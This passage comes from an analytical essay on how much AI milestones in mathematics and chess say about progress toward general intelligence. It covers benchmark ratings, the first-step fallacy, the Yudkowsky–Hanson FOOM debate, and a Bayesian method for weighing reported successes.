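The scores come from different exam papers, so the seven extra points are weak evidence of greater skill. The more important change, shown in the last two rows, is that the general models needed no translator and kept to the contestants' time limit. But formal systems had not fallen behind on the problems themselves. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the six in 2025, with proofs in Lean.

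Hassabis says that AlphaProof laid the foundation for Google's most capable general models and that AlphaGo inspired Deep Think's approach. Google trained Deep Think partly on theorem-proving data, so it probably benefited from the earlier specialised work. But OpenAI's model matched Deep Think's gold-medal score in the same contest without AlphaProof, so AlphaProof may have helped Google but was not necessary for reaching gold.

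General models then improved quickly. Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematical problems whose fourth tier is at research level. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% for the company's next flagship, which it also sells for programming and office work. Before its release, the model had helped to solve long-open mathematical problems.

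Several famous problems fell that autumn:

| Result | Date in 2026 | System |
|---|---|---|
| Local smoothing conjecture, on how sharply waves can focus | October | OpenAI's models |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory in four dimensions | October | OpenAI's AI |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum computers | November | Physical Superintelligence's research system, running an Anthropic model |
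| VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP | November | separate proofs from Anthropic and OpenAI |

The third case is the easiest to classify. The Quantum Insider (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that Physical Superintelligence, a startup, built its system around an unreleased Anthropic model, and that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Anthropic names its general-purpose model Claude as the author of its mathematical papers, which suggests that a general-purpose model also produced its proof of VP ≠ VNP. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, so the authorship of its proofs is weaker evidence of what kind of model produced them. An unreleased model may also have had extra training in mathematics, so "general-purpose" is a fair description of its model family but perhaps not of every step in its training.

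Lean, which AlphaProof depended on, also played a part in these proofs, but often at a different stage. AlphaProof searched in Lean from the first step. OpenAI (2026), in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, says that its models found the proof of the local smoothing conjecture on October 18 and that a Lean version followed the next day. Lean is older than AlphaProof and began at Microsoft, so its use with the newer models is not evidence that they were developed from AlphaProof.

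### How much of the gain could games explain?

The ECI gives a rough upper limit on what reasoning training could have added. If the trend for earlier models had continued, the best model in June 2026 would have scored about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162, so reasoning models and everything that came with them account for around 19 points. Game research can account for only part of that, because OpenAI had its own programme of reinforcement learning, the base models kept improving, and companies spent far more on computing.

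If progress had been about to slow down, the estimate would be too low, and reasoning training would deserve credit for more than 19 points. Some researchers feared in 2024 that training on text was becoming too expensive and that good data was running short, and Brown saw o1 as the way past these limits. But AlphaGo or Libratus would deserve that credit only if, without them, nobody would have combined reinforcement learning with language models for several more years, and Sutskever's early work makes that hard to believe. A delay of some months is more plausible, since Brown recalls that even people inside OpenAI disagreed about how much to invest in the early results.

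By 2024 specialised systems were also building on general ones. AlphaProof used Gemini to prepare its training problems, AlphaGeometry 2's best ideas came from a language model, and all of AlphaEvolve's suggestions came from Gemini. Deep Blue's victory owed nothing to general-purpose models, because none existed. When a specialised system reaches a milestone today, forecasters should check whether it contains a language model. If it does, the milestone may result from general progress that has already happened, and treating it as a sign of further gains would count that progress twice.

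## Can general-purpose models now do what the specialised systems did?

General-purpose models overtook specialised systems at mathematics within a year or two, but they are still far behind at chess. The best of them now play like strong club players. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts the specialised engine Stockfish at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the highest rating ever reached by Magnus Carlsen, the leading human player. The available ratings suggest that no general-purpose model can yet beat a world champion on its own, as Deep Blue did in 1997, although these models are improving at chess much faster than Stockfish is.

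### A hundred new puzzles

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions that appear nowhere else, because a model may have memorised well-known chess problems from its training text. To make them, a program plays six random moves for each side, then lets Stockfish finish the game at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searches the game for positions where only one move was best and the weaker version missed it. The program discards positions with obvious answers, such as capturing an undefended piece. About five simulated games yield one puzzle.

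The model receives each position as a line of text, with letters for pieces and numbers for runs of empty squares. It can write up to a million tokens (words or word fragments) before it submits a move, and it gets credit only for the best move. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so guessing at random would score around 3%.

When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, the best score by a leading model was below 40%. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 64% in July 2026, the highest of 55 models. Epoch AI released a second version in October, mainly to fix problems with how models submitted answers, such as running out of tokens before submitting one. It reran every model it could and found broadly similar scores.

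Five human players also tried 20 puzzles each. The top two got 75% right, and the others got 50%, 47% and 40%, for an average of 57%. Their puzzles were somewhat harder than the full set, since models score 5.4 percentage points lower on them on average. Adjusting for this lowers GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 64% to about 59%, which is close to the human average but well below the top two players.

This comparison can't give the model a precise rating. On 20 puzzles, luck alone can move a score of 75% by almost 20 percentage points either way. The two top scorers were rated 2400 and 2035, while a player rated 2265 got half the puzzles wrong.

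### Whole games

Games are harder than puzzles because one bad move can undo many good ones. In *LLM Chess*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 4.2% of its moves at medium reasoning effort. If blunders occur at random, a player with that rate will make at least one in 82% of 40-move games.

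In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data-science contests, held a chess tournament for eight language models. TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown* reports that o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Carlsen, who was commentating, estimated Grok's rating at around 800, slightly above a beginner's, and o3's at 1200, about the level of an ordinary hobby player. He was judging by eye from a handful of games.

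In a more systematic test, Kolasani and colleagues had most of their models play 30 games each against a program that picks legal moves at random. Reasoning models won 45% of these games on average. The others won less than 1%, usually because they failed to give a valid move or instruction. The researchers then tested some of the better models against a chess engine with adjustable strength. The best of these, o3 at low effort, had an estimated Elo rating of 758.

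In February 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess leaderboard, a large improvement on Google's previous generation of models. Kaggle also added poker, in the two-player form that Libratus had won at. But the poker tournament set language models against one another, so its results can't show how the models compare with Libratus or with professionals.

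The LLM Chess test continued as a public leaderboard, where GPT-5.5 had reached 1532 by May, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. GPT-5.5 was released a year after o3 and scored 774 points higher. Stockfish and its predecessors gained about 50 points a year.

In July, *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results for 13 language models tested in more than 800 chess games. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. The games were probably played before the strongest models of 2026 were released, because conference papers take months to appear.

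By early December, all the latest leading models ranked above Maia-1100 on another public rating list, which uses programs with known ratings on the chess site Lichess. A version of Google's Gemini 4 was rated 2243, GPT-6 Astra 1996 and Claude Fable 5.2 1867. The Gemini and Claude ratings are based on only 13 and 11 games, so each could be wrong by 200 points or more. GPT-6 Astra's rating is based on 61 games and could be wrong by about 100.

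Lichess ratings tend to be higher than official ones. Converted roughly to official ratings, Gemini 4 is at about 2130, GPT-6 Astra at 1760 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1650. Regan rated Deep Blue's 1997 moves at 2850. Taken at face value, the 720-point gap means Gemini 4 would score less than 2% against Deep Blue.

At the recent pace, general-purpose models would close that gap within a year or two. The pace may not last, because part of the gain was a one-time improvement from learning to make legal moves reliably.

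### Why one model gets several ratings

GPT-5.5 scored 1532 on LLM Chess but only 464 on the Lichess-based list at the same reasoning effort. Illegal moves probably explain much of the difference. LLM Chess lets the model look up the legal moves and gives it several attempts. The Lichess-based list follows official chess rules, under which a second illegal move loses the game.

GPT-5.5's first attempt at a move was legal 97.6% of the time. If the errors fall at random, the model will make at least two, and so lose, in about a quarter of 40-move games. Even against an opponent that moves at random, it could then score at most 75%, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 190 points. The list fixes the random player's rating at 400, so if GPT-5.5 played only that opponent, its rating could not get much above 590, however good its legal moves were. GPT-6 Astra's first attempts are legal 99.5%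 of the time, so it would lose only about 2% of its games this way.

The way a test presents the game also affects models' scores. Kolasani and colleagues changed one part of the presentation at a time and had two models play 30 games against the random player under each condition. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

| Condition | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 62% | 73% |
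| Board as a single line of text | 63% | 95% |
| Legal moves always shown | 68% | 93% |
| No list of legal moves | 37% | 87% |
| Board and legal moves supplied, so the model only has to move | 72% | 97% |

Some of these differences could be luck, since 30 games is a small sample. But o4-mini's rise from 73% to more than 90% under three of the conditions suggests that much of its trouble was with the procedure. Some models do much better with help finding legal moves. On another test, ChessBench, providing a list of legal moves raised a Claude Opus model's share of legal moves from 8% to 73%, according to *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (jonathan, 2026). This is weak evidence because the post relies on a summary written by a language model.

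Ratings also differ between leaderboards because they are based on different opponents. According to the notes to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, LLM Chess ties its ratings to Chess.com, whose players form a separate pool from those on Lichess. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1511 on that leaderboard and 1869 on a third one, which Doroshenko also tracks.

Ratings based on puzzles can be even more misleading. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave GPT-4o an "adjusted Elo" of 1790 because it solved half of 1,000 puzzles, even though 13% of its answers were illegal moves. When Kolasani and colleagues had a later version of GPT-4o play whole games against the random player, it won one, lost two and drew 27.

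### Why the engines' skill stayed in the engines

Superhuman chess programs had existed for well over a decade before the first large language models, but the usual training of a language model does not give it their abilities. An engine's skill is in its search code and in the weights of a network that takes board positions as input. A language model's training text may include thousands of recorded games and articles about Stockfish, but these give the moves and some commentary, and leave out nearly all the positions an engine examined to choose those moves.

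Training on text about chess has not given language models a reliable understanding of the game either. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) tested a range of models in *ChessQA* on 3,500 questions, with tasks ranging from identifying legal moves to choosing the comment that best explains a position. They found persistent weaknesses in all five categories of question, including the basic rules.

A language model also can't imitate an engine's search by writing it out. If it needed 50 tokens to describe and judge a position, it could cover 20,000 positions with the million tokens that Epoch AI allows for each puzzle. An engine that examines a million positions a second would cover that many in a fiftieth of a second. Kelly describes language models as relying on pattern recognition to narrow the choice of moves, much as people do. That greatly reduces the search needed, but a model can then overlook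 a reply that an engine would have checked.

AlphaZero's weights were updated as it played itself, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can learn from a game only by reading notes or a record of it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game, repeatedly and found little evidence that they learned from experience.

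### Supplying the missing skill

Developers can train a language model on an engine's output. Stockfish scores a large number of positions, and training then rewards the model for giving the move Stockfish rates highest. The model learns to predict the result of a search the engine has already done. Stockfish's own network learned from Leela's scores in much the same way.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, specifically for chess, and its performance came close to that of much larger reasoning models. It was still a modest player, since none of the models in the study could beat Maia-1100. The training also has to be repeated for each new subject.

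A Princeton model called Queen, released in October 2026, goes further by building part of an engine into the language model. Its board-reading network comes from Leela, and a small language model reads that network's output, then writes a move and the reasons for it. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) gives these ratings from the developers' paper:

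| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| Leela's network alone | 2987 |
| Queen, which combines the network and the language model | 2697 |
| The language model without the network | 514 |

Queen plays at grandmaster strength, but nearly all of that strength comes from Leela's specialised network. Adding the language model makes the network's play worse. The network alone is rated 290 Elo points above Queen, which means it would score about 84% against Queen. However, Queen can give reasons for its moves in words, which Leela can't do.

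A general-purpose model can also match a specialised system by running it. The chess program Stockfish is free, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than other models at operating a computer. A model that can start Stockfish, enter the position and copy the answer will play as well as Stockfish. Tests of chess skill forbid this, as human tournaments do, because the results would reflect the program's skill rather than the player's.

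Whether a model finds a good chess move itself or gets it from a specialised program matters a great deal for forecasting, though it hardly matters to someone who just wants the move. A model can use a program only where somebody has already built one. It must also call the program at the right time and describe the problem correctly, which is easy in chess and much harder in a field like medicine.

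### Capability as one quantity

GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on research-level mathematics problems but plays chess like an average club player, so a single measure of capability can't represent both results. Models also rank differently in chess than in mathematics. On the Lichess-based list, Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, does at least as well as GPT-6 Astra, released seven months later.

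An older pair of models shows a much larger reversal. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023, has a rating of 1643 on that list after 118 games. GPT-4, which is more capable in most other respects, has a rating of 6 after 204 games, far below the random player, partly because it makes so many illegal moves. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct has an older design that simply continues a given text, including a written chess game, so it may have benefited from seeing many recorded games in training.

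Different abilities still tend to improve together. Kolasani and colleagues found a moderate correlation between models' results at chess and at competitive programming, and reasoning models are better at both. An index such as the ECI captures what these abilities have in common. But Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* shows that Chess Puzzles is only one of 59 tests behind the ECI, so a model could improve greatly at chess with little change in its ECI score.

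## How much does one success say about progress towards general intelligence?

GPT-6 Astra solves research problems in mathematics and plays chess like an average club player. Someone who had heard only about the mathematics would probably think the system was closer to general intelligence than would someone who had seen only its chess. People have drawn such conclusions from single results since the 1950s, and critics have called this a mistake for almost as long.

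### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, gave the mistake its name, the first-step fallacy. In a talk that the philosopher Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes, he described researchers who get a computer to do something new and then treat the remaining steps as an exercise in technical skill. He thought it was much easier to get from nothing to a poor performance than from a poor performance to a good one. The reasoning he objected to runs roughly as follows:

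1. A program has done something, in a narrow area, that no program could do before.
2. Narrow abilities and general intelligence lie on one line, so a gain in the narrow area is a move along it.
3. The remaining steps are of much the same kind and difficulty as the one just taken.
4. General AI is therefore closer, and more work of the same sort will reach it.

Bar-Hillel argued that the remaining steps are harder than the first. Dreyfus thought he conceded too much by treating the first success as a step towards the goal at all. To call it one, researchers need some reason to believe that more steps of the same sort would eventually reach the goal, and Dreyfus thought they had no such reason.

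Dreyfus's evidence was a 1968 collection of programs edited by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI. The most general of them, Ross Quillian's program for storing the meanings of words, defined only 50 to 60 words. Minsky estimated that it held a few hundred facts and that great intelligence would need about a million. He also admitted that the programs in the book would bog down as their files grew. Dreyfus wanted to know whether Quillian's store of data would grow in proportion to the number of words or much faster. He found many hopeful statements in print but little information on this.

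Those programs did stall, much as SHRDLU did. But Dreyfus was arguing against hand-written rules and stores of separate facts. Today's language models learn from examples, so his argument applies less strongly to them.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, extends this criticism to newer systems in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She notes that people described Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 in turn as first steps towards something much larger. She repeats a joke by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, that such claims are like saying the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Like Dreyfus, she sees common sense as the recurring obstacle to this progress. By this she means basic knowledge of objects, causes and other people, and the ability to use it in new situations.

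### No guarantee, or no evidence?

These arguments show that an early success does not guarantee a later one, but they do not show that it is no evidence at all. A success is evidence for a hypothesis if it was more likely to happen with the hypothesis true than with it false. The monkey's climb in the joke is not evidence of a coming moon landing, because monkeys climb trees just as often whether or not anyone is about to reach the moon. If a monkey launched a small rocket, that would be evidence, even if the rocket only flew a short distance.

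The joke therefore assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether a particular milestone is more like the tree or the rocket. Deep Blue was much like the tree. Chess machines had been improving steadily for decades, and one would have beaten Kasparov at about that time whether general AI was ten years away or two hundred.

People disagree much more about GPT-3. OpenAI built its next models on the same basic design, with more training and computing power, and within about six years general-purpose models were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In 2021 Mitchell counted conversational companions among the technologies that had turned out much harder to build than people expected. By June 2026, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, she described users who treat chatbots as companions, therapists or even romantic partners.

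She still does not accept that such models are intelligent in the way people are. They have no body, no drives of their own and no stake in whether an answer is true, and she thinks their odd errors are a sign of this. Much of the dispute over GPT-3 is about what general intelligence means. If it means doing many kinds of task, GPT-3 was clearly an early step towards it, but if it means understanding the world as people do, the later successes don't settle whether GPT-3 was such a step.

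GPT-3 is also a hand-picked example. Its defenders choose it because the work continued, just as critics choose SHRDLU because the work stopped. Someone making a forecast in 1970 or 2020 could not have known how the work would turn out.

### What the critics say in 2026

Mitchell's main objection now is that AI ability is "jagged", with excellent results on some problems and surprising failures on others that look much the same. One of her examples comes from researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but a model that subtracts the small ones gets 185. Every model they tested did substantially worse on these problems than on the originals.

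Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, so the study is weak evidence of how often such mistakes happen today. But it illustrates why people misjudge these systems. A person who can do advanced mathematics will almost certainly get the kiwi problem right, and we expect the same of a machine. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

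Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes two recent results. Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a problem that had been open for 60 years, and the model supplied the main idea. Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues published a test of abstraction and prediction on which some newer language models did worse than older ones. Anyone who had seen only one of these results would have guessed wrong about the other. Zenil's standard is a flawless predictor, which no human could match either, so low scores on his test don't undermine the mathematical result.

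Mathematics may be a weaker test of Mitchell's view than it appears. Her 2021 paper had already listed complex mathematical problems, along with chess, Go and translation, among the things that had proved easier for machines than walking down a crowded pavement, so the proofs of 2026 can't count for much against her view. Success at something she had called hard would count for more, such as the party game charades, an example she borrowed from the psychologist Gary Marcus.

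Her claim about common sense is harder to check. In March she maintained that AI still lacks it despite rapid progress, according to KPCW's *AI sounds smart but still doesn't understand* (2026). Without an agreed test, supporters and critics can keep disagreeing however well the models perform. She also wants better tests, and in August she discussed how to build them in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

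Other critics accept that the models are intelligent but doubt how much follows from that. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda, 2026), a Bloomberg column, begins with OpenAI's models solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Three years earlier, the company had described its models as good at grade-school mathematics. Mukunda argues that the result does not carry over to curing cancer, where feedback is slow and messy. He adds that the Los Alamos laboratory, with its celebrated physicists, accounted for only 4% of the cost of the first atomic bombs, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80%.

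The point about feedback matches the conditions under which AlphaGo's method transferred. But the comparison with Los Alamos is about how quickly a capable system changes the world, so a forecaster could accept it and still expect general AI soon.

### One line or many dimensions?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing intelligence on a single line. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. A system can be good at one kind of goal and bad at others, and nobody has a principled way to list the many possible goals and environments and decide how much each should count. Any overall score is therefore one arbitrary choice among many equally reasonable ones.

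In an invented example, system A scores 98 out of 100 in mathematics and 20 in handling physical objects, while system B scores 60 in both. Which system is further along depends on how much weight each ability gets. If the two count equally, A averages 59 and B averages 60. If mathematics counts for 60% of the total, A gets 66.8 and B still gets 60.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the ability of AI systems "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman skill with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject. KataGo fits the description well, since its play is superhuman but vulnerable to ring attacks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves cite image-recognition programs that confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle, and they compare such mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody takes as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

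Their conclusion implies that neither a success on one test nor a ridiculous failure is enough to settle whether a system has broad ability. By this standard, Mitchell's kiwis and OpenAI's theorems are both evidence about only a small part of a very large range of possible tasks.

The size of the region depends on how strongly abilities are correlated, which the argument doesn't establish. Height and shoe size are different quantities, but either is a fair guide to the other. If the abilities of AI systems also tend to rise together, a result on one is evidence about others, even though no single quantity underlies them. Among general-purpose models, abilities such as chess and competitive programming are moderately correlated. A specialised system may have no other abilities to correlate. Stockfish, for example, only plays chess, so gaining another thousand rating points would not enable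 it to translate a sentence.

The argument also suggests that a forecaster should replace "general intelligence" with a more definite target. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* quotes one from OpenAI's charter: systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". Someone must still decide how much each kind of work counts, but wages at least provide weights that no AI company chose.

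### What AlphaGo Zero did and did not settle

From 2008 onwards, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to make an enormous gain in one place within weeks or even hours, which he called "FOOM". He thought perhaps ten insights, and possibly only one or two important ones, separated the programs of the day from human-level AI. Hanson expected progress to come from thousands of small insights and a huge stock of knowledge, contributed by many organisations.

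Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view that AI could make rapid gains. The program learned Go without human games, discarding centuries of human knowledge about Go, and played better for it. He concluded that the value of accumulated human knowledge would do little to prevent rapid gains. He also noted that a single company had pulled ahead with a simple design, without needing components from a wider industry. Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, with no self-improving AI involved. He granted that AlphaGo was not general and that Go is a closed system that suits self-play.

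Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for fast progress in narrow areas. Computing already had many simple tools that far outperform people at jobs such as sorting lists, and AlphaGo Zero added one more. Most work in an economy needs complicated combinations of tools, so he took the program as very little evidence about broad AI. In effect, he was saying its success was about as likely on his view as on Yudkowsky's.

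Yudkowsky's own post gives that reply some support. He says he would not have predicted AlphaGo and would have lost money betting against the speed of its gains. An event that surprises both sides is evidence for the side it surprised less, but neither man had written down a probability beforehand that would show which side that was.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of roughly 700 pages of their debate, compared the two men's predictions with what had happened since. The table gives its main comparisons.

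| Subject | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Outcome by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a vast database of facts that people entered by hand | almost no chance of working | promising | language models far surpassed it |
| Improvements made by one AI project | would mostly stay there | would spread as designs converged | most projects used neural networks, usually transformers |
| Computing power | less important than algorithms; a 2008 desktop might run a human-level mind | essential | leading systems needed vastly more of it |
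| Human knowledge | a good enough design could skip much of it | very important | AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, but GPT-4 learned from a large share of human writing |

The review puts Hanson slightly ahead. It also says that the StarCraft and Dota 2 programs needed human data to start training, which would also support his side. That is true of AlphaStar, but OpenAI Five learned by self-play.

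The evidence on simple general methods supports Yudkowsky more than these rows suggest. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo commented under the 2017 post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. A standard design with a great deal of computing power was beating many specialised programs, and a year later it had improved substantially just by getting bigger. General-purpose models have since overtaken specialised ones at competition mathematics as well. Yudkowsky has said that he was arguing for this sort of generality in his debate with Hanson, but the review found no clear statement of that prediction there.

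Later events have mostly supported Hanson's view of how progress spreads. DeepSeek published a rival to OpenAI's o1 within four months, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, and the ECI has risen fairly steadily instead of jumping at one laboratory. None of this tests FOOM, which requires an AI that does most of the work of improving AI. AI is now closer to meeting that condition. Mukunda reports Anthropic's figure that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company's engineers merge.

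After AlphaGo Zero, the next large gains in general capability came from training on human text, so the system's most tempting lesson, that AI could do without human data, turned out to be bad advice.

### Which successes reach the public

Forecasters hear about only a selection of AI results. In another comment under Yudkowsky's post, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz wondered why DeepMind had not tried the method on chess. He later added that negative results go unreported, so there might be many interesting failures unknown to outsiders. DeepMind did publish a successful chess result within two months, but the public might never have learned of a failure.

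Companies also choose which successes to show. According to The Yale Review, announcements of new systems nearly always include benchmark results, usually on benchmarks where the new system beats its competitors. Missed milestones get less attention, and few people probably noticed when the researchers' forecasts for Angry Birds failed.

Sceptics also choose their examples selectively, and a list of forecasts that overestimated progress proves no more than a list of forecasts that underestimated it. Mitchell recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists. Hinton's mistaken forecast relied on the inference that Bar-Hillel had warned about. But researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to master Atari games years later than it did.

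People also tend to value a milestone less once a machine has passed it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention chess, which people regarded as a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. The lower valuation is sometimes justified, because the way a machine wins can show that the task needed less general ability than people had thought. But if sceptics discount every success once it happens, no success could change their minds.

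Naming a milestone in advance and giving it a probability guards against all of these habits. Longterm Wiki, which keeps a record of public forecasts, lists a 2021 bet in which Yudkowsky gave a probability of more than 16% to AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. General-purpose models reached the gold standard in July 2025. The wiki marks the forecast as correct, which is generous, since someone who says 16% may well expect the event not to happen. It would be fairer to compare the forecast with a rival's. If another forecaster had said 8%, an observer who had trusted the two equally should now give Yudkowsky's view twice as much weight as the other's.

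### Putting numbers on a milestone

The same reasoning applies to general AI. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% belief that general AI will arrive soon, and picks one milestone to watch. She thinks it has a 15% chance of falling this year if general AI is coming soon and a 10% chance if it isn't. If the milestone falls, her new belief is:

(0.20 × 0.15) / (0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.03 / 0.11 = 27%

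This is a noticeable change, but general AI is still unlikely to arrive soon. The result depends on the ratio of 15% to 10%, so a milestone with chances of 60% and 40% would have had the same effect.

Now suppose she did not pick a milestone in advance. There are ten milestones with the same chances as before, each independent of the others, and she hears only that at least one has been reached. The probability of that was 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%, if general AI is coming soon, and 1 − 0.90^10, or 65%, if it isn't. Her belief that it is coming soon rises only to 24%, because at least one success was likely in either case.

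If she can find out what happened to all ten, she can do much better:

| Milestones that fell, out of ten | Belief in general AI soon |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 36% |

With exactly one success, her belief should fall below the 20% she started with, because nine other milestones could also have been reached but were not. A newspaper would report the one success, and a reader who never heard about the other nine milestones would wrongly raise their belief.

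It also matters whether the milestones are independent. If AI systems solve four famous mathematical problems in one autumn, each with the same 15-to-10 ratio, someone who treats them as four separate pieces of evidence will raise their estimate from 20% to 56%. But if a single improvement in the models made all four possible, the second, third and fourth add little, and the right estimate may be not far above 27%. The results of autumn 2026 are probably somewhere in between, because they came from at least two companies' models, but developers train those models in broadly similar ways.

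Most of the disagreement in this section is about the ratio. A strict believer in the first-step fallacy would say that the milestone is equally likely whether or not general AI is on the way, which leaves the forecaster at 20%. Someone who thought it three times as likely with general AI on the way would move her to 43%. The formula doesn't show who is right, but using it requires each side to state how likely it thinks the milestone was in each case.

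### Questions to ask about a new milestone

A forecaster who reads about the next famous success will rarely have exact probabilities, but she can still narrow down how much it should change her mind by asking a few questions.

- Did anyone name this milestone in advance, and what became of the others on the same list? The Olympiad gold medal passes the first half of this test. For most records that a company announces on the day of a product launch, there was no list.
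- How likely was the success if general AI is still decades away? For Deep Blue the answer was "about as likely", so its victory should have changed very little.
- What kind of system did it? A result from a general-purpose model says more about breadth than one from a program that can do nothing else.
- How much of the result came from extra hardware, data and staff, the adjustments that Brundage made for AlphaGo?
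- Does the task she really cares about allow many quick attempts with an automatic score? If not, a success in mathematics or games is a poor guide to it.
- How does the same system do at something its makers did not choose to advertise? GPT-6 Astra's chess is more useful here than another mathematics score.
- What would have lowered her estimate? In the invented example, the chosen milestone will probably not fall this year, and when the year ends without it she should move from 20% down to 19%.
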